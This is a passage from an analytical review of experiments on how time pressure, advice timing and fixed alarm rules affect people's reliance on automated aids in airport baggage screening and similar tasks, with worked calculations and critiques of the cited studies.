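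Stress is another possible explanation, because people in a hurry are often stressed. In *Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions With Automation*, McGuire and Bernkopf (2023) interpret Rice and Keller's result as a switch from deliberate to intuitive decisions, and tested whether stress without a time limit would cause the same switch. They put half of 80 participants, most of them military officers or other active-duty personnel, through a standard laboratory procedure for inducing stress. The procedure raised levels of the stress hormone cortisol but had no significant overall effect on how often participants followed an AI's advice. Among men who did not know they were earning money for correct answers, stress lowered reliance on the more accurate of two AI systems. The effect that Rice and his colleagues found therefore probably depends on the shortage of time itself.

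The consistency explanation fits the retention study less well. If hurried students followed the aid only because they had no time for doubts, their doubts should have returned when they had more time. Rice and colleagues explain that study by saying that students discovered they did better when they followed the aid. That is a change of belief about the aid, which is close to a change in trust. Perhaps time pressure first makes people consistent, and they then learn from their success that the aid is good. To find out, researchers would need to measure both consistency and trust in each session.

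### Easy and difficult targets

Tunstall and Rice varied both time pressure and the difficulty of the search, and found that time pressure helped less when the targets were easy to find. They describe the benefit once as existing only for difficult targets and once as smaller for easy ones. The second description is safer because it claims less. *Time pressure has limited benefits for human-automation performance* (Tunstall, Rice and colleagues, 2014) repeated the theme a year later.

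The break-even rule predicts this, because a person who finds targets easily has less to gain from an accurate aid. The figures below are for a 95% accurate aid and assume that hurrying lowers the screener's own accuracy by five points and makes her follow the aid on 90% of bags instead of 50%.

| | Easy targets | Difficult targets |
|---|---|---|
| Screener alone, with time | 92% | 70% |
| With the aid, with time | 93.5% | 82.5% |
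| With the aid, in a hurry | 94.2% | 92% |

Hurrying adds less than one point with the easy targets and 9.5 with the difficult ones. The table assumes that the aid is equally accurate on both kinds of target, which a researcher can arrange with a simulated aid. If a real detector were right on only 80% of the difficult bags, hurrying would add only 3.5 points there.

Hua and colleagues seem to have run into the same limit. In their first experiment, people were unexpectedly good at matching faces without help. The results were in the predicted direction but were not statistically significant, even with a large sample. The researchers suspected that participants had too little room to improve, so they repeated the experiment with harder pairs of faces.

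In the second experiment, 129 people judged 78 pairs, each shown for two, five or ten seconds. They first answered on their own, then saw a simulated recognition system's decision and gave a final answer. The researchers had told them, truthfully, that the system was right on 92.3% of trials. Its advice improved accuracy at all three durations, and did so most under higher time pressure. Yet people's final answers were still less accurate, on average, than the system's.

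This is strong evidence of underreliance, because the participants knew how accurate the system was and many had barely seen the faces. It is weaker evidence that hurrying people is useful. Suppose someone follows the system on a random half of trials, whatever the time limit. If she is right 80% of the time alone, the system's advice raises her accuracy by about six points, to 86%. If hurrying lowers her own accuracy to 70%, the same advice raises it by 11 points, to 81%. Hurrying increases her gain from the system, but she is no more willing to follow it and ends up less accurate. Rice and Keller's finding was more surprising, because their hurried participants were at least as accurate as the aid, while the unhurried ones were less accurate than it.

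Participants in the face-matching experiment followed the system too rarely to get the best overall result, but they also accepted some of its mistakes. The system was wrong on six of the 78 pairs, two at each duration, and people's accuracy on those pairs fell after they saw its decision.

### If the aid later got worse

The habit that students learned in the retention study was good because the aid stayed 95% reliable. An airport's aid could become less reliable if a software update made it worse or passengers started carrying a type of knife that was rare in its training data. If the aid's accuracy fell from 95% to 60%, the screener in the earlier examples would be eight percentage points less accurate by following it on nine bags in ten instead of half.

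In the retention study, Rice and colleagues did not test whether people who had been hurried into following a good aid would keep following it after it became worse, and no later experiment seems to have done so. Their drone study is relevant because people who hurried with an unreliable aid did worse. But it tested the effect of time pressure while people were under it, not whether a habit built with a good aid carries over to a bad one.

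McGuire and Bernkopf ran the closest test of an aid that performed worse than people expected, though without time pressure. Their participants had to work out which of three numbers came next in a sequence, and could change their answer after seeing an AI's choice. They worked with two AI systems in alternating runs of ten trials. The researchers told them that both systems were right about 90% of the time, but one was right only 60% of the time. When participants disagreed with the worse system, they switched to its answer in 51% to 60% of cases, depending on the condition. They switched significantly more often for the better system, so they did notice the difference, after 40 practice trials and during another 100.

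That is mildly reassuring, but the experiment could not show whether people abandon an aid when following it harms them. Participants disagreed with the two systems on 56% of trials. If their errors were unrelated to the systems' errors and they were equally likely to pick either wrong number, this rate implies that they were right only about half the time on their own. In that case, even the "unreliable" system was more accurate than they were, and they would have done best to always accept its answer.

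Time pressure might also make it harder to adjust to a worse aid. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure on automation use?*, Tatasciore and Loft had people manage uncrewed vehicles with automated advice, and those with less time were less accurate in deciding when to accept it. This loss of accuracy differs from following an aid too often, and it would do harm even with a good aid. It is unknown whether people who learned to comply under pressure would still be poor at spotting bad advice once they had more time.

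Adding a third session to the retention study would test the danger directly. One group of students would have learned to comply under time pressure, and the other would always have had plenty of time. Both groups would now work without time pressure, using an aid whose reliability had dropped to 60% without warning. The researchers could then count how many trials each group took to stop following the aid, and how many targets the students missed before then.

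## The view that hurrying people into reliance does not help

Tobias Rieger and Dietrich Manzey, psychologists at the Technical University of Berlin, looked for the benefit of time pressure in luggage screening and did not find it. They agree with Rice that people make poor use of accurate aids, but they reject his remedy of hurrying them. A screener has to search an image before judging it, and with less time she searches less thoroughly. An aid may catch some of the weapons she then overlooks, but with more time she would have overlooked fewer.

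### A good aid and a poor one at two speeds

In their 2020 paper, Rieger and Manzey had people judge luggage images alone, with a highly reliable aid, or with an aid of low reliability. Each participant had 4.5 seconds per image in some trials and 9 seconds in others. In one experiment, participants saw the aid's advice before inspecting the image. In the other, they inspected the image first, then saw the advice and made their final decision.

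When the advice came first, hurrying people lowered their performance whether or not they had an aid. When the advice came second, hurrying lowered performance only among people without an aid. Hurrying them never improved overall performance, even with the highly reliable aid.

This is hard to reconcile with Rice, because people with an aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone, so they presumably had something to gain by following the good aid more often. Either hurrying did not increase their reliance, or the increase was too small to make up for the accuracy they lost.

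Late advice protected screeners partly because, when they follow the aid on half of all bags, hurrying harms their performance only half as much. A smaller loss is also harder to detect, so some harm may have gone unnoticed. But the same reasoning applies when the advice comes first, and there the harm was clear. Perhaps people search less carefully after seeing an all-clear, while those who search first can compare the advice with their own independent opinion. However, Rieger and Manzey tested the two orders in separate experiments, so their evidence about order is less direct than their evidence about speed.

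### Searching through a small window

A year later, Rieger and colleagues studied the search itself. They showed each luggage image in full for a fifth of a second and then greyed it out. To see any of it again, participants had to use the mouse to move a small rectangle that uncovered about 6% of the image at a time. Each area turned grey again when the rectangle moved on, so the computer could record how much of the image a person had examined before deciding.

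The 45 participants were novices. Twenty-one had five seconds per image and 24 had ten. Everyone judged 240 images, 120 with an aid's advice and 120 without, and half the images contained a gun or a knife. These are the averages over both kinds of trial:

| | 5 seconds per image | 10 seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 83.7% | 90.4% |
| Sensitivity (d<sub>a</sub>) | 1.96 | 2.81 |
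| Time taken for a correct answer | 3.2 seconds | 4.8 seconds |
| Share of the picture uncovered per second | 14.7% | 11.3% |

Hurried participants moved the window faster, but they also gave up sooner on harmless bags. People usually uncover more of a harmless image because they stop searching once they find a weapon. Participants with ten seconds uncovered 23 percentage points more of the harmless images than of the images with weapons, while those with five seconds uncovered only 17 points more. When a bag contained a weapon, hurried participants uncovered about as much of the image as participants with ten seconds did, but they searched faster and missed more weapons. Their hit rate was 9.4 points lower, and their false alarm rate was 4 points higher.

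Some of those extra misses may be a result of the experiment's rules. The researchers counted running out of time as a judgement that the bag was harmless, so anyone still searching a dangerous bag after five seconds was recorded as missing the weapon. An airport screener who needs more time can stop the belt. One hurried participant apparently used the rule as a way to answer, letting the time run out whenever there seemed to be no weapon. Hurrying did lower sensitivity, but the experiment probably exaggerates how far time pressure makes people lean towards passing a bag.

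Hurrying also made people depend more on where weapons usually were. In each half of the experiment, 70% of the weapons lay in the same quarter of the image. With ten seconds, participants found weapons equally often there and elsewhere, but with five seconds they did 4.8 points better when the weapon was there. Favoring the usual place is sensible when time is short, unless someone is deliberately hiding the weapon.

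### An aid about as accurate as its users

The aid in this experiment was right on 85% of images. Participants were right on 86.3% with its advice and 88.3% without it, so on average it made them slightly worse. Time pressure did not detectably change the aid's effect on accuracy, response time or the amount of searching. Rieger and colleagues took this as a failure to replicate the benefit Rice reported, and found no evidence that hurried people depended more on the aid.

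Such a dependence could hardly have shown up in accuracy here. If hurrying lowered accuracy as much with the aid as without it, unaided participants were right on about 91% of images with ten seconds and about 85% with five. Hurried participants were therefore at the break-even point, where following the aid more often leaves accuracy unchanged.

The search records are better evidence. At both speeds, participants with the aid stopped searching harmless bags sooner than those without it, so they were using its all-clears to some extent. If hurrying had made them rely on the aid much more, this difference should have grown under time pressure, but it did not detectably grow. But with only 21 people in one group and 24 in the other, a moderate change could have gone undetected.

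Participants could also have gained from the aid, but only by treating its all-clears and alarms differently. In every 60 images, it missed one weapon and wrongly flagged eight harmless bags, so 22 of its 23 all-clears were correct but only 29 of its 37 alarms were. A hurried participant who was right on 85% of images alone could have accepted every all-clear and judged the flagged bags herself. If her errors were unrelated to the aid's, she would have been right on about 89% of images. Participants knew that the aid could make both kinds of error, but nobody told them how rare its misses were. Hurrying did not lead them to this strategy, and Rice's account gives no reason to expect that it would.

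### A more reliable aid in a medical task

In *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, Rieger and Manzey had people search for target letters in a simulated medical task. People working alone performed worse when hurried, but a highly reliable aid made up for the loss. According to the summary by Hua and colleagues, people with the aid also searched less when hurried, which suggests that they relied on it more. They still performed worse than the aid did alone.

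This is the Berlin result closest to Rice's. Time pressure apparently raised reliance on a good aid, and following the aid made up for the accuracy that people lost by hurrying. But making up for that loss is not a reason to hurry people. The result is useful to an airport that already has long queues, because hurrying will harm its screeners' performance less if their aid is accurate.

### AI advice against the clock

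Experiments on AI advice outside luggage screening have mostly found that people who are short of time benefit more from advice than people with plenty of time, but do not end up more accurate.

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest example. Participants solved logic puzzles by choosing a medicine for a sick alien. The best medicine earned one point and a second-best one earned half a point. The AI recommended the best medicine on 60% of puzzles, a second-best one on 20% and a wrong one on 20%, so its recommendations were worth an average of 0.70 points. It also gave a reason that participants could check against the rules on the screen. Time pressure came from a 60-second countdown for each puzzle, which turned red at zero, but participants could keep working after that.

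In the larger experiment, 316 people each worked for 20 minutes, either with or without the countdown. The table leaves out a group that received a mixture of the three kinds of help.

| | Average score, no countdown → countdown | Seconds per puzzle | Share of bad advice matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.66 → 0.51 | 86 → 44 | – |
| Advice first | 0.77 → 0.74 | 76 → 41 | 41% → 59% |
| Advice after an initial answer | 0.79 → 0.76 | 79 → 55 | 36% → 44% |

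The countdown lowered scores by 0.15 points per puzzle when people worked alone but by only 0.03 when they had advice. It also made them work much faster. With advice first, they earned about 1.1 points a minute with the countdown and 0.6 without it. Someone with many routine decisions to make might accept slightly lower scores in exchange for speed, but that trade is less attractive in a job where one missed weapon matters more than a delay.

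Swaroop and colleagues define overreliance as giving the same answer as an AI that is wrong or second-best. When the advice came first, this became significantly more common under time pressure. But the measure counts single errors and doesn't establish that people followed the AI too often. People working alone scored 0.51 under time pressure, far below the AI, and 0.66 without time pressure, only slightly below it. Hurried participants therefore had much better reason to take the AI's advice, and doing so led to some extra errors of this kind.

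A smaller experiment with 159 people gave a weaker result. The countdown appeared in every other five-minute block, so everyone worked both with and without it. When advice came first, participants matched 56% of bad advice under time pressure and 51% otherwise, but the difference was not significant. Swaroop and colleagues noticed that people kept working quickly after the countdown disappeared, which resembles the habit that Rice's group found in its retention study. The same habit may have affected the 2020 luggage experiments, in which everyone worked at both speeds. If participants carried it from the fast trials into the slow ones, their reliance at the two speeds would have looked more alike. The experiment with the mouse avoided this problem by using separate groups, and it still found no increase.

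Time pressure can also make people worse at telling good advice from bad. Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, asked 302 people to say whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. People typically get about 55% of such reviews right. The researchers picked reviews so that the AI was wrong on half of them, which meant participants could not gain by following it more often. Participants first answered alone, then saw the AI's advice and gave a final answer. In some trials they earned a bonus only if they were right within 30 seconds.

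Among participants who saw the AI's reasons, as highlighted words or a written explanation, the time limit lowered the share of their own mistakes they corrected and made them abandon right answers more often. The drop in corrections was significant only with written explanations. Participants who saw no reasons mainly became more likely to abandon right answers. If hurried participants had simply followed the AI more, they would also have corrected more of their mistakes. Overall accuracy fell slightly. Participants hurried more than they had to, taking about 20 seconds per review. When Haduong and Smith instead threatened to deduct money for wrong answers, participants spent 40% longer on their first judgement but were hardly any more accurate.

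These results can't be evidence against hurrying people who have a good aid, because the AI was right only half the time. They do show that people who can tell good advice from bad lose some of that skill when they hurry. The simple equation leaves out this loss because it assumes that people choose at random when to follow advice. An accurate aid has to make up for this loss as well.

In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) expected time pressure to make soldiers rely more on AI. Thirty-six military cadets and officers had 4 or 15 seconds to decide whether to launch a simulated drone strike, with or without AI advice. The researchers reported that neither time nor advice affected how often participants attacked. The attack rate is a poor measure of reliance, because if the AI recommended attacking in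 some scenarios and holding back in others, participants could follow it more often without changing the total number of attacks. Advice and time pressure each made participants feel less responsible for their decisions. On a scale from −100 to 100, advice lowered the average rating from 75 to 69 and time pressure lowered it from 73 to 71.

### Advice before or after a first judgement

Swaroop and colleagues suggest that early advice acts as an anchor. People start from the AI's answer and adjust it as they think, so they adjust it less when time is short. When the advice comes second, they already have an answer of their own, so time pressure should make them keep it. They cite an experiment by Cao and colleagues that fits this account, in which participants always answered once before seeing the AI's advice. Giving participants less time to study the problem did not consistently increase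 their reliance, and giving them less time to reconsider after the advice usually reduced it.

Hurrying people can therefore push them towards the aid or away from it, depending on which answer they have when time runs out. But anchoring alone can't explain the luggage results. Hurried people who got the highly reliable aid's advice first still lost accuracy, and advice protected accuracy only when it came second. If the early advice had acted as an anchor, hurried people should have followed the aid more often and lost less accuracy than people without one.

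In the puzzle experiment, advice protected people about equally well whether it came early or late, but hurried participants took 14 seconds longer per puzzle with late advice. The extra time may be worthwhile for some people. In an exploratory analysis, Swaroop and colleagues split participants by how often they matched bad advice. On hard puzzles with the countdown running, those who matched it more often scored 55% with early advice and 70% with late advice. The others scored about the same with both but were faster with early advice. People who matched bad advice more often in the first half of the session also tended to do so in the second half, so an employer could in principle identify who needs late advice.

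Without time pressure, it seems to matter little whether people see the advice before or after they first answer. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, used an AI that was right on 92.5% of pairs of faces. In one of their experiments, 86 people saw its judgement either from the start or only after giving an answer that contradicted it. With delayed advice, they were right on 93.2% of pairs, slightly more than the AI but not significantly more than with immediate advice.

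Delaying the advice had a benefit and a drawback that nearly cancelled out. When participants saw the advice only after a disagreement, they rejected correct advice less often and accepted wrong advice less often. But sometimes they made the same mistake as the AI on their first try, and then nothing prompted them to look again. Counting those cases, 2.8% of their decisions agreed with a wrong AI judgement, compared with 2.1% when they saw the advice from the start. A screener would face the same problem if her aid alerted her only to disagreements and both were likely to misjudge the bag.

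Kokje and colleagues also let 80 participants ask for advice when they wanted it. They asked on about a quarter of the pairs and were no more accurate overall than when the advice was always there. The evidence for showing advice second to hurried screeners therefore comes mainly from one luggage experiment by Rieger and Manzey. The design is reasonable to test at a checkpoint, but an airport would need to measure how the extra step affects its queues.

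### Explaining the advice to people in a hurry

If hurried people judge advice badly, a designer might try to make the advice easier to judge. Tatasciore and Loft tested this with their task of assigning uncrewed vehicles to missions. Participants had 12 or 25 seconds to accept or reject each recommendation. The researchers also varied the aid's transparency, so that it showed either more or less of the information behind each recommendation.

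When the aid was more transparent, people were more accurate in deciding when to accept its advice, and they trusted it more. Hurrying them lowered their accuracy and made their workload feel heavier, and transparency did not reduce either effect.

One plausible reason is that an explanation takes time to read. Consistent with this, the written explanations in the hotel review experiment improved people's use of the AI's advice when there was no special pressure, but the time limit eliminated that improvement. A coloured box around a suspect object probably takes a screener less time to use than either kind of text, because it marks where to look. None of these experiments tested such a box under time pressure.

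### How strong the time pressure has to be

Rieger and colleagues offer two reasons why their results differ from Rice's. The first is that the earlier studies put people under much stronger time pressure. The second is that in the experiment with the mouse, the aid was only moderately reliable and the task was fairly easy, so people were right not to rely on the aid too much.

The second reason means that Rice may still be right. He claimed a benefit for highly reliable aids, and an aid that is no better than its hurried users cannot test that claim. The experiment is good evidence that haste impairs the search for weapons, but it provides little evidence about what a better aid would do, which Rieger and colleagues acknowledge remains unclear.

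The 2020 experiments are harder for Rice to dismiss, because they included a highly reliable aid and people mostly did worse than their aid. Weak time pressure is the more promising explanation for these results. Participants in the later experiment had five seconds per image but took only 3.2 seconds on average when they answered correctly, so many of them had time to search and form their own opinion. The 4.5-second limit in the 2020 experiments was nearly as long.

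Moderate time pressure may be worse than either none or a great deal. It damages a person's own judgement without making her give it up. The figures below are invented, but they show how both sides could be right about a 95% accurate aid:

| Time pressure | Share of bags on which she follows the aid | Her accuracy on the others | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 80% | 87.5% |
| Moderate | 60% | 70% | 85% |
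| Extreme | 95% | 55% | 93% |

Under moderate time pressure, the screener loses more accuracy from her own mistakes than she gains from the aid. Under extreme time pressure, she is almost guessing on the bags she judges herself, but she judges so few that her mistakes barely affect her overall accuracy. This would explain why Rice and Keller's hurried participants did about as well as their aid while those in Berlin did not.

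The face-matching experiment by Hua and colleagues suggests that a short look at the image is not enough to produce the last row. Their figures imply that people's first answers were right on about 63% of pairs after a two-second look and 68% after ten seconds. People changed their answers on 17.7% of pairs after the shorter look and 14.8% after the longer one, which Hua and colleagues describe as greater reliance under time pressure. But hurried people also disagreed with the system more often, because they made more mistakes. With either viewing time, people switched on a little under half of the pairs where they disagreed with the system. Their final accuracy was 77.6% after two seconds and 79.8% after ten, both far below the system's 92.3%.

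These participants had very little time to look but as much time as they liked to decide. If Rice is right that people need time to talk themselves out of good advice, the limit has to be on the time to decide, because a limit on looking alone would leave them free to do so. Yet the work by Cao and colleagues suggests that limiting decision time reduces reliance when people have already given their own answer. The strongest case for hurrying people is therefore narrow. The aid must be clearly more accurate than they are, its advice must come first, and they must have too little time to form a competing opinion.

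Nobody has shown that hurrying professional screeners into relying on the aid would work. A screener so rushed that she follows the aid on 95% of bags contributes almost nothing to the decision and will no longer catch the weapons the aid misses. An airport that is satisfied with the aid's own accuracy can let the aid decide, without hurrying anyone.

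## The view that a fixed rule should settle who decides

Hurrying a screener may change how often she follows her aid, but she still decides about each bag. An airport can replace her decision with a fixed rule. It can search every bag that sets off the aid's alarm, whatever she thinks, or let the aid clear bags without anyone seeing them. The case for such rules comes mainly from Swiss researchers who test professional screeners working with explosives detectors and found that screeners reject many correct alarms.

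Airports already differ in how they treat these alarms. According to CASRA's *Science & Security* (2019), screeners in some countries examine the highlighted area on the monitor and decide whether it is harmless, a procedure called on-screen alarm resolution. In other countries, every bag that triggers an alarm automatically goes to officers for a second search.

### Searching every bag with an alarm

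Hättenschwiler, Sterchi and colleagues (2018), in *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage*, compared the two procedures with screeners from two international airports. Detection was better when the machine's alarm was final than when screeners resolved alarms on screen or had no aid. The false alarm rate was slightly higher, but the researchers considered it acceptable. Screeners with less than a year's experience gained most from an aid. Experienced screeners were already good at detecting complete bombs, and the aid helped them only with explosive material on its own.

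Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2022), in *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty*, analysed the performance of 98 professional screeners who searched for bombs, guns and knives hidden in notebooks, water kettles and other electronic devices. An airport can have passengers take devices out of their bags or leave them in, and can have screeners resolve alarms or send the bags straight to a search, which gives four options. The experiment tested only the two in which screeners resolve alarms, plus a group without an aid. The case for searching every bag that triggers an alarm is therefore inferred from how the aid performed alone.

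Each screener judged 384 images, 16 of which contained a bomb. The aid raised an alarm on 12 of the bombs and on 34 harmless images, so only about a quarter of its alarms were correct. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the others.

| | Devices screened separately | Devices left in bags |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alarms that screeners rejected | 42% | 54% |
| False alarms that screeners rejected | 87% | 92% |
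| Bombs without an alarm that screeners missed | 60% | 82% |
| Bombs flagged, screeners resolving alarms | 54% | 39% |
| Bombs flagged if every alarm led to a search | 85% | 80% |

The aid alone would have flagged 75% of the bombs, so screeners lowered the hit rate by overruling it. They had some ability to tell its correct alarms from its false ones, but with bombs this well hidden, that ability was too weak to justify dismissing so many correct alarms.

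Searching every bag that triggered the alarm would have sent five or six more bombs to the officers, but it would also have added about 30 searches among the 336 harmless images. Bombs are extremely rare at an airport, so practically all the extra searches there would be of harmless bags, roughly nine in every 100 that pass through. The calculation assumes that officers find the bomb once they have the bag, and that screeners keep examining the other bags as carefully as before.

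The rule would probably save little time at the monitor. Screeners had up to 15 seconds per image, and their response times on harmless images did not differ significantly between the groups with and without an aid. The rule would add time at the search table. Huegli and colleagues still recommend it, and would let passengers leave their devices in their bags, which speeds up the queue.

*Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance* (Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger, 2020), an earlier paper from the same group, recommends giving screeners clear instructions on how to respond to alarms when fewer than half of them are correct. Real prohibited items are so rare that airports are nearly always below that threshold. Most searches prompted by an alarm are therefore wasted, and the reason to search anyway is that missing a bomb is so much worse than opening a harmless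 bag.

Screeners are still needed. In *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* (Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues, 2025), the aid again alarmed on 75% of bombs, but screeners flagged between 90% and 93% of all bombs, including most of those the aid had missed. These bombs were not built into electronic devices. The paper therefore recommends searching every bag that triggers an alarm while screeners continue to inspect all the images. Another reason it gives for a rule is that an explosives alarm in the wrong place can lead a screener to miss a knife elsewhere in the bag.

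Hügli and Schwaninger (2025) suggest a milder instruction: inspect the whole image whenever there is an alarm. This requires no extra searches and might help the screener find the knife, but it would not stop a screener from looking at a correct alarm and rejecting it.

### Two rules applied to 33,819 bags

The Swiss experiments concern alarms for explosives. For a wider range of items, and for rules about all-clears as well as alarms, the best data come from Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Application of human-in-the-loop hybrid augmented intelligence approach in security inspection system*. They took 33,819 images from Chinese airport checkpoints, together with the decisions that more than 100 inspectors had made on them, and ran detection software on the same images. A security expert then judged who had been right:

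| | Should be rejected | Should be cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Both rejected the bag | 7,448 | 479 |
| Only the inspector rejected it | 339 | 745 |
| Only the software rejected it | 840 | 4,473 |
| Both cleared it | 0 | 19,495 |

From these counts it is possible to work out how the inspectors and the software each did alone, and how two simple rules for combining them would have done. (The paper's own "false alarm rate" is the share of rejections that were wrong, so its figures differ from those below.)

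| Who decides | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector alone | 90.3% | 4.9% | 93.9% |
| Software alone | 96.1% | 19.7% | 84.4% |
| Reject if either objects | 100% | 22.6% | 83.2% |
| Reject only if both object | 86.3% | 1.9% | 95.1% |

The inspectors were far more accurate overall than the software, but they missed more than twice as many prohibited items. Rejecting a bag only when both the inspector and the software flag it gives the highest overall accuracy, but it also misses the most prohibited items.

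The best arrangement depends on how much worse a miss is than a needless search. Rejecting a bag when either the inspector or the software objects catches 840 more items than the inspectors alone but also stops 4,473 more harmless bags, so it is worth doing if a miss is more than 5.3 times as bad as a needless search. Rejecting a bag only when both object lets 339 more items through than the inspectors alone and stops 745 fewer harmless bags, so it is worth doing only if a miss is less than 2.2 times as bad. Between those values, the inspectors should decide alone. Letting the software decide alone is never the best of the four arrangements.

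Huang and colleagues propose two rules that should give exactly these results. Under "Reject-priority", the software's rejections are final and an inspector checks the bags it clears, so a bag gets through only if both clear it. Under "Clear-priority", the software's all-clears are final and an inspector checks the bags it rejects, so a bag is stopped only if both reject it.

For Reject-priority, the paper's numbers match the table. For Clear-priority, it reports a hit rate of 96.1%, while the table gives 86.3%. The difference comes from the 840 bags that the software correctly rejected but the inspectors had cleared. The paper describes a rule that lets these bags through, but counts them as stopped in its results. Perhaps some inspectors would have changed their minds on seeing the software's alarm, but the hit rate would reach 96.1% only if they did so for all 840 bags. That is hard to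 believe, given that the Swiss screeners rejected about half of their aid's correct alarms.

### How far to trust the 100%

The perfect hit rate for Reject-priority follows from how the researchers determined which decisions were correct. One expert reviewed the images and assessed the decisions, and the results show no wrongly cleared bag among the 19,495 that inspector and software both cleared. Nobody had opened these bags to check, because the inspectors had let them through. An expert looking at the same image is also most likely to overlook the kind of item that both the inspector and the software missed.

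The number of missing cases can be roughly estimated. If the inspectors' errors were unrelated to the software's, both would have missed about 38 prohibited items (339 × 840 / 7,448). If their errors had a correlation of 0.3, the value used earlier for a screener and her aid, the number would be about 320, and the hit rate of Reject-priority would fall to 96.4%. The missing cases do not change the cost comparison, because these bags get through under all four arrangements.

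Reject-priority would also make prohibited items rarer in the images inspectors see. In the original data, about one image in four contained a prohibited item. Once the software has removed the images it rejects, that falls to one in 61, and people tend to flag a smaller share of targets when targets are rarer. Inspectors would probably find fewer than the 339 items attributed to them in the calculation.

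About 82% of the inspectors' rejections were for power banks. A group of rare items that included knives, alcohol, tools and mercury made up 1.6% of the inspectors' rejections and none of the software's. Under Clear-priority, a bag with a knife and nothing else of interest would most likely have passed without anyone looking at it. The data are mainly evidence about finding power banks, and they provide very little about finding weapons.

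The paper also overstates the time saved, because it counts each re-inspected image twice when it divides the total time by the number of images. It reports 21.2 seconds per image for inspectors alone, 8.1 for Reject-priority and 6.0 for Clear-priority. Per bag, the last two figures are 13.0 and 8.4 seconds. These are calculated as if an inspector always needed 21.2 seconds for an image, and they leave out the time spent on the searches that follow. Reject-priority would have stopped 14,324 bags, compared with the inspectors' 9,011.

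Huang and colleagues recommend Reject-priority for airports and borders, and Clear-priority for parcels and for metro stations at rush hour. European airports, however, are preparing to adopt alarm-only viewing, which amounts to Clear-priority.

### Plain, graded and hidden advice

A small laboratory trial has tested a rule that hides images the aid judges safe. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, had students search baggage images at a simulated metro checkpoint, with nine seconds per image and a forbidden item in 30% of them. Plain alarms read "Danger" or "Safe". Graded alarms added "Warning" and "Possible safe" for less certain cases. In the third format, the aid hid every image it judged safe, and the student checked only the rest. Each student viewed 100 images in each format, and the aid's reliability stayed the same across all three.

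With plain alarms, students and aid together had a higher sensitivity (d′) than the aid alone, but by less and less as the aid improved:

| Reliability of the aid | d′, aid alone | d′, student with plain alarms | Gain in d′ | Items hidden per 100 images in the third format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.05 | about 1.8 | 70% | 9 |
| 80% | 1.68 | about 2.4 | 41% | 6 |
| 90% | 2.56 | about 2.8 | 11% | 3 |

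These gains in d′ look smaller when expressed as accuracy. If misses and false alarms are equally likely, the students raised accuracy from 70% to about 81% with the worst aid and from 90% to about 92% with the best.

The experiment had no condition in which students worked alone, so it can't show whether the aid helped them, and the 70% doesn't measure the benefit of having one. Zhou puts the unaided d′ of most participants at roughly 2. If that is right, students with the 70% aid did slightly worse than they would have without it, and the large "gain" means only that they did much better than a poor aid.

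At 90% reliability, d′ with graded alarms was 1.87, well below the aid's own 2.56 and significantly below that with plain alarms. The doubtful messages alone can't easily explain this, because only about 16 images in 100 carried one. A student who accepted every confident message and guessed on the other 16 would have scored a d′ of nearly 2.4. So the students probably overruled some of the confident advice too. Seeing that the aid was sometimes unsure may have made them doubt it in general, though that is a guess.

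This partly supports the fixed-rule view, because students with a good aid did better when it gave them less to deliberate about. But only 18 students provided usable data, six at each level of reliability. One of the excluded students was dropped for being less accurate than the aid, which is one of the outcomes the experiment was meant to detect. At 70% and 80% reliability, the two formats did not differ significantly, so the paper's advice to use graded alarms with weaker aids is based mostly on what students said they preferred.

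The paper does not report sensitivity for hidden all-clears, on the grounds that the format changes the task too much to compare. It does report trust ratings. Students with the 90% aid rated this format highest on all five measures, although only one difference was significant. Those with the 70% aid found it unacceptable and wanted to check every "safe" image themselves.

### Bags that nobody sees

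The argument for automatic clearing is stronger at an airport than in Zhou's experiment, because weapons are much rarer there. If 100 bags in 100,000 contain a weapon, the earlier aid, with a hit rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 5%, clears 94,910 bags, five of which contain a weapon. A screener who inspected all the cleared bags and caught four of the five weapons would look at nearly 24,000 images for each weapon found. If she missed unalarmed weapons as often as the Swiss screeners missed unalarmed bombs in electronic devices, she would find one or two of the five. Under alarm-only viewing, about one in 54 of the images she sees contains a weapon, instead of one in 1,000, which should make her more willing to flag what she sees.

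Automatic clearing causes trouble when it is combined with on-screen alarm resolution. Suppose the screener rejects one correct alarm in five, as she would if she had a hit rate of 80% and ignored the alarm when judging each image. The checkpoint then finds 76 of the 100 weapons, fewer than the 80 she would have found with no aid. If every alarm led to a search, the checkpoint would find up to 95, but staff would also search 4,995 harmless bags. Automatic clearing is therefore much safer where the airport does not let screeners dismiss alarms, though the EU regulation allows them to.

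Bielby (2026), in *Smiths Detection's automated prohibited items detector gains ECAC certification*, reports that the approval of the Smiths software covers alarm-only screening. SeeTrue says that in its own version, the detector for guns and knives works alongside a certified explosives detector, and a bag skips the screener only if it passes both. This reduces the danger from a bomb, which the first detector was never meant to find, but not from a knife that neither detector recognises.

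Software's misses are also more predictable than a person's. One screener may overlook a knife that her colleague would have spotted, so a smuggler can't count on the miss. Software that clears a certain knife at a certain angle will tend to clear it again, at every airport with the same version. Someone who discovered such a gap could use it repeatedly, and under automatic clearing no person would be in a position to notice. Having screeners look at a random sample of the cleared bags would hardly help. In the example above, a 1% sample would contain, on average, one missed weapon for every 2 million bags screened. Airports would learn more by regularly sending known weapons through the detector, including kinds rare in its training data.

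The worry about skill is harder to assess. Huang and colleagues warn that inspectors who rely on a machine may become less alert and that novices may learn less, but they tested neither. A screener on alarm-only viewing would see about 5% of the images she sees now. She would get more practice with weapons per image but far less with ordinary, harmless bags, and it is unclear how well she would cope if the software failed and she had to inspect everything again.

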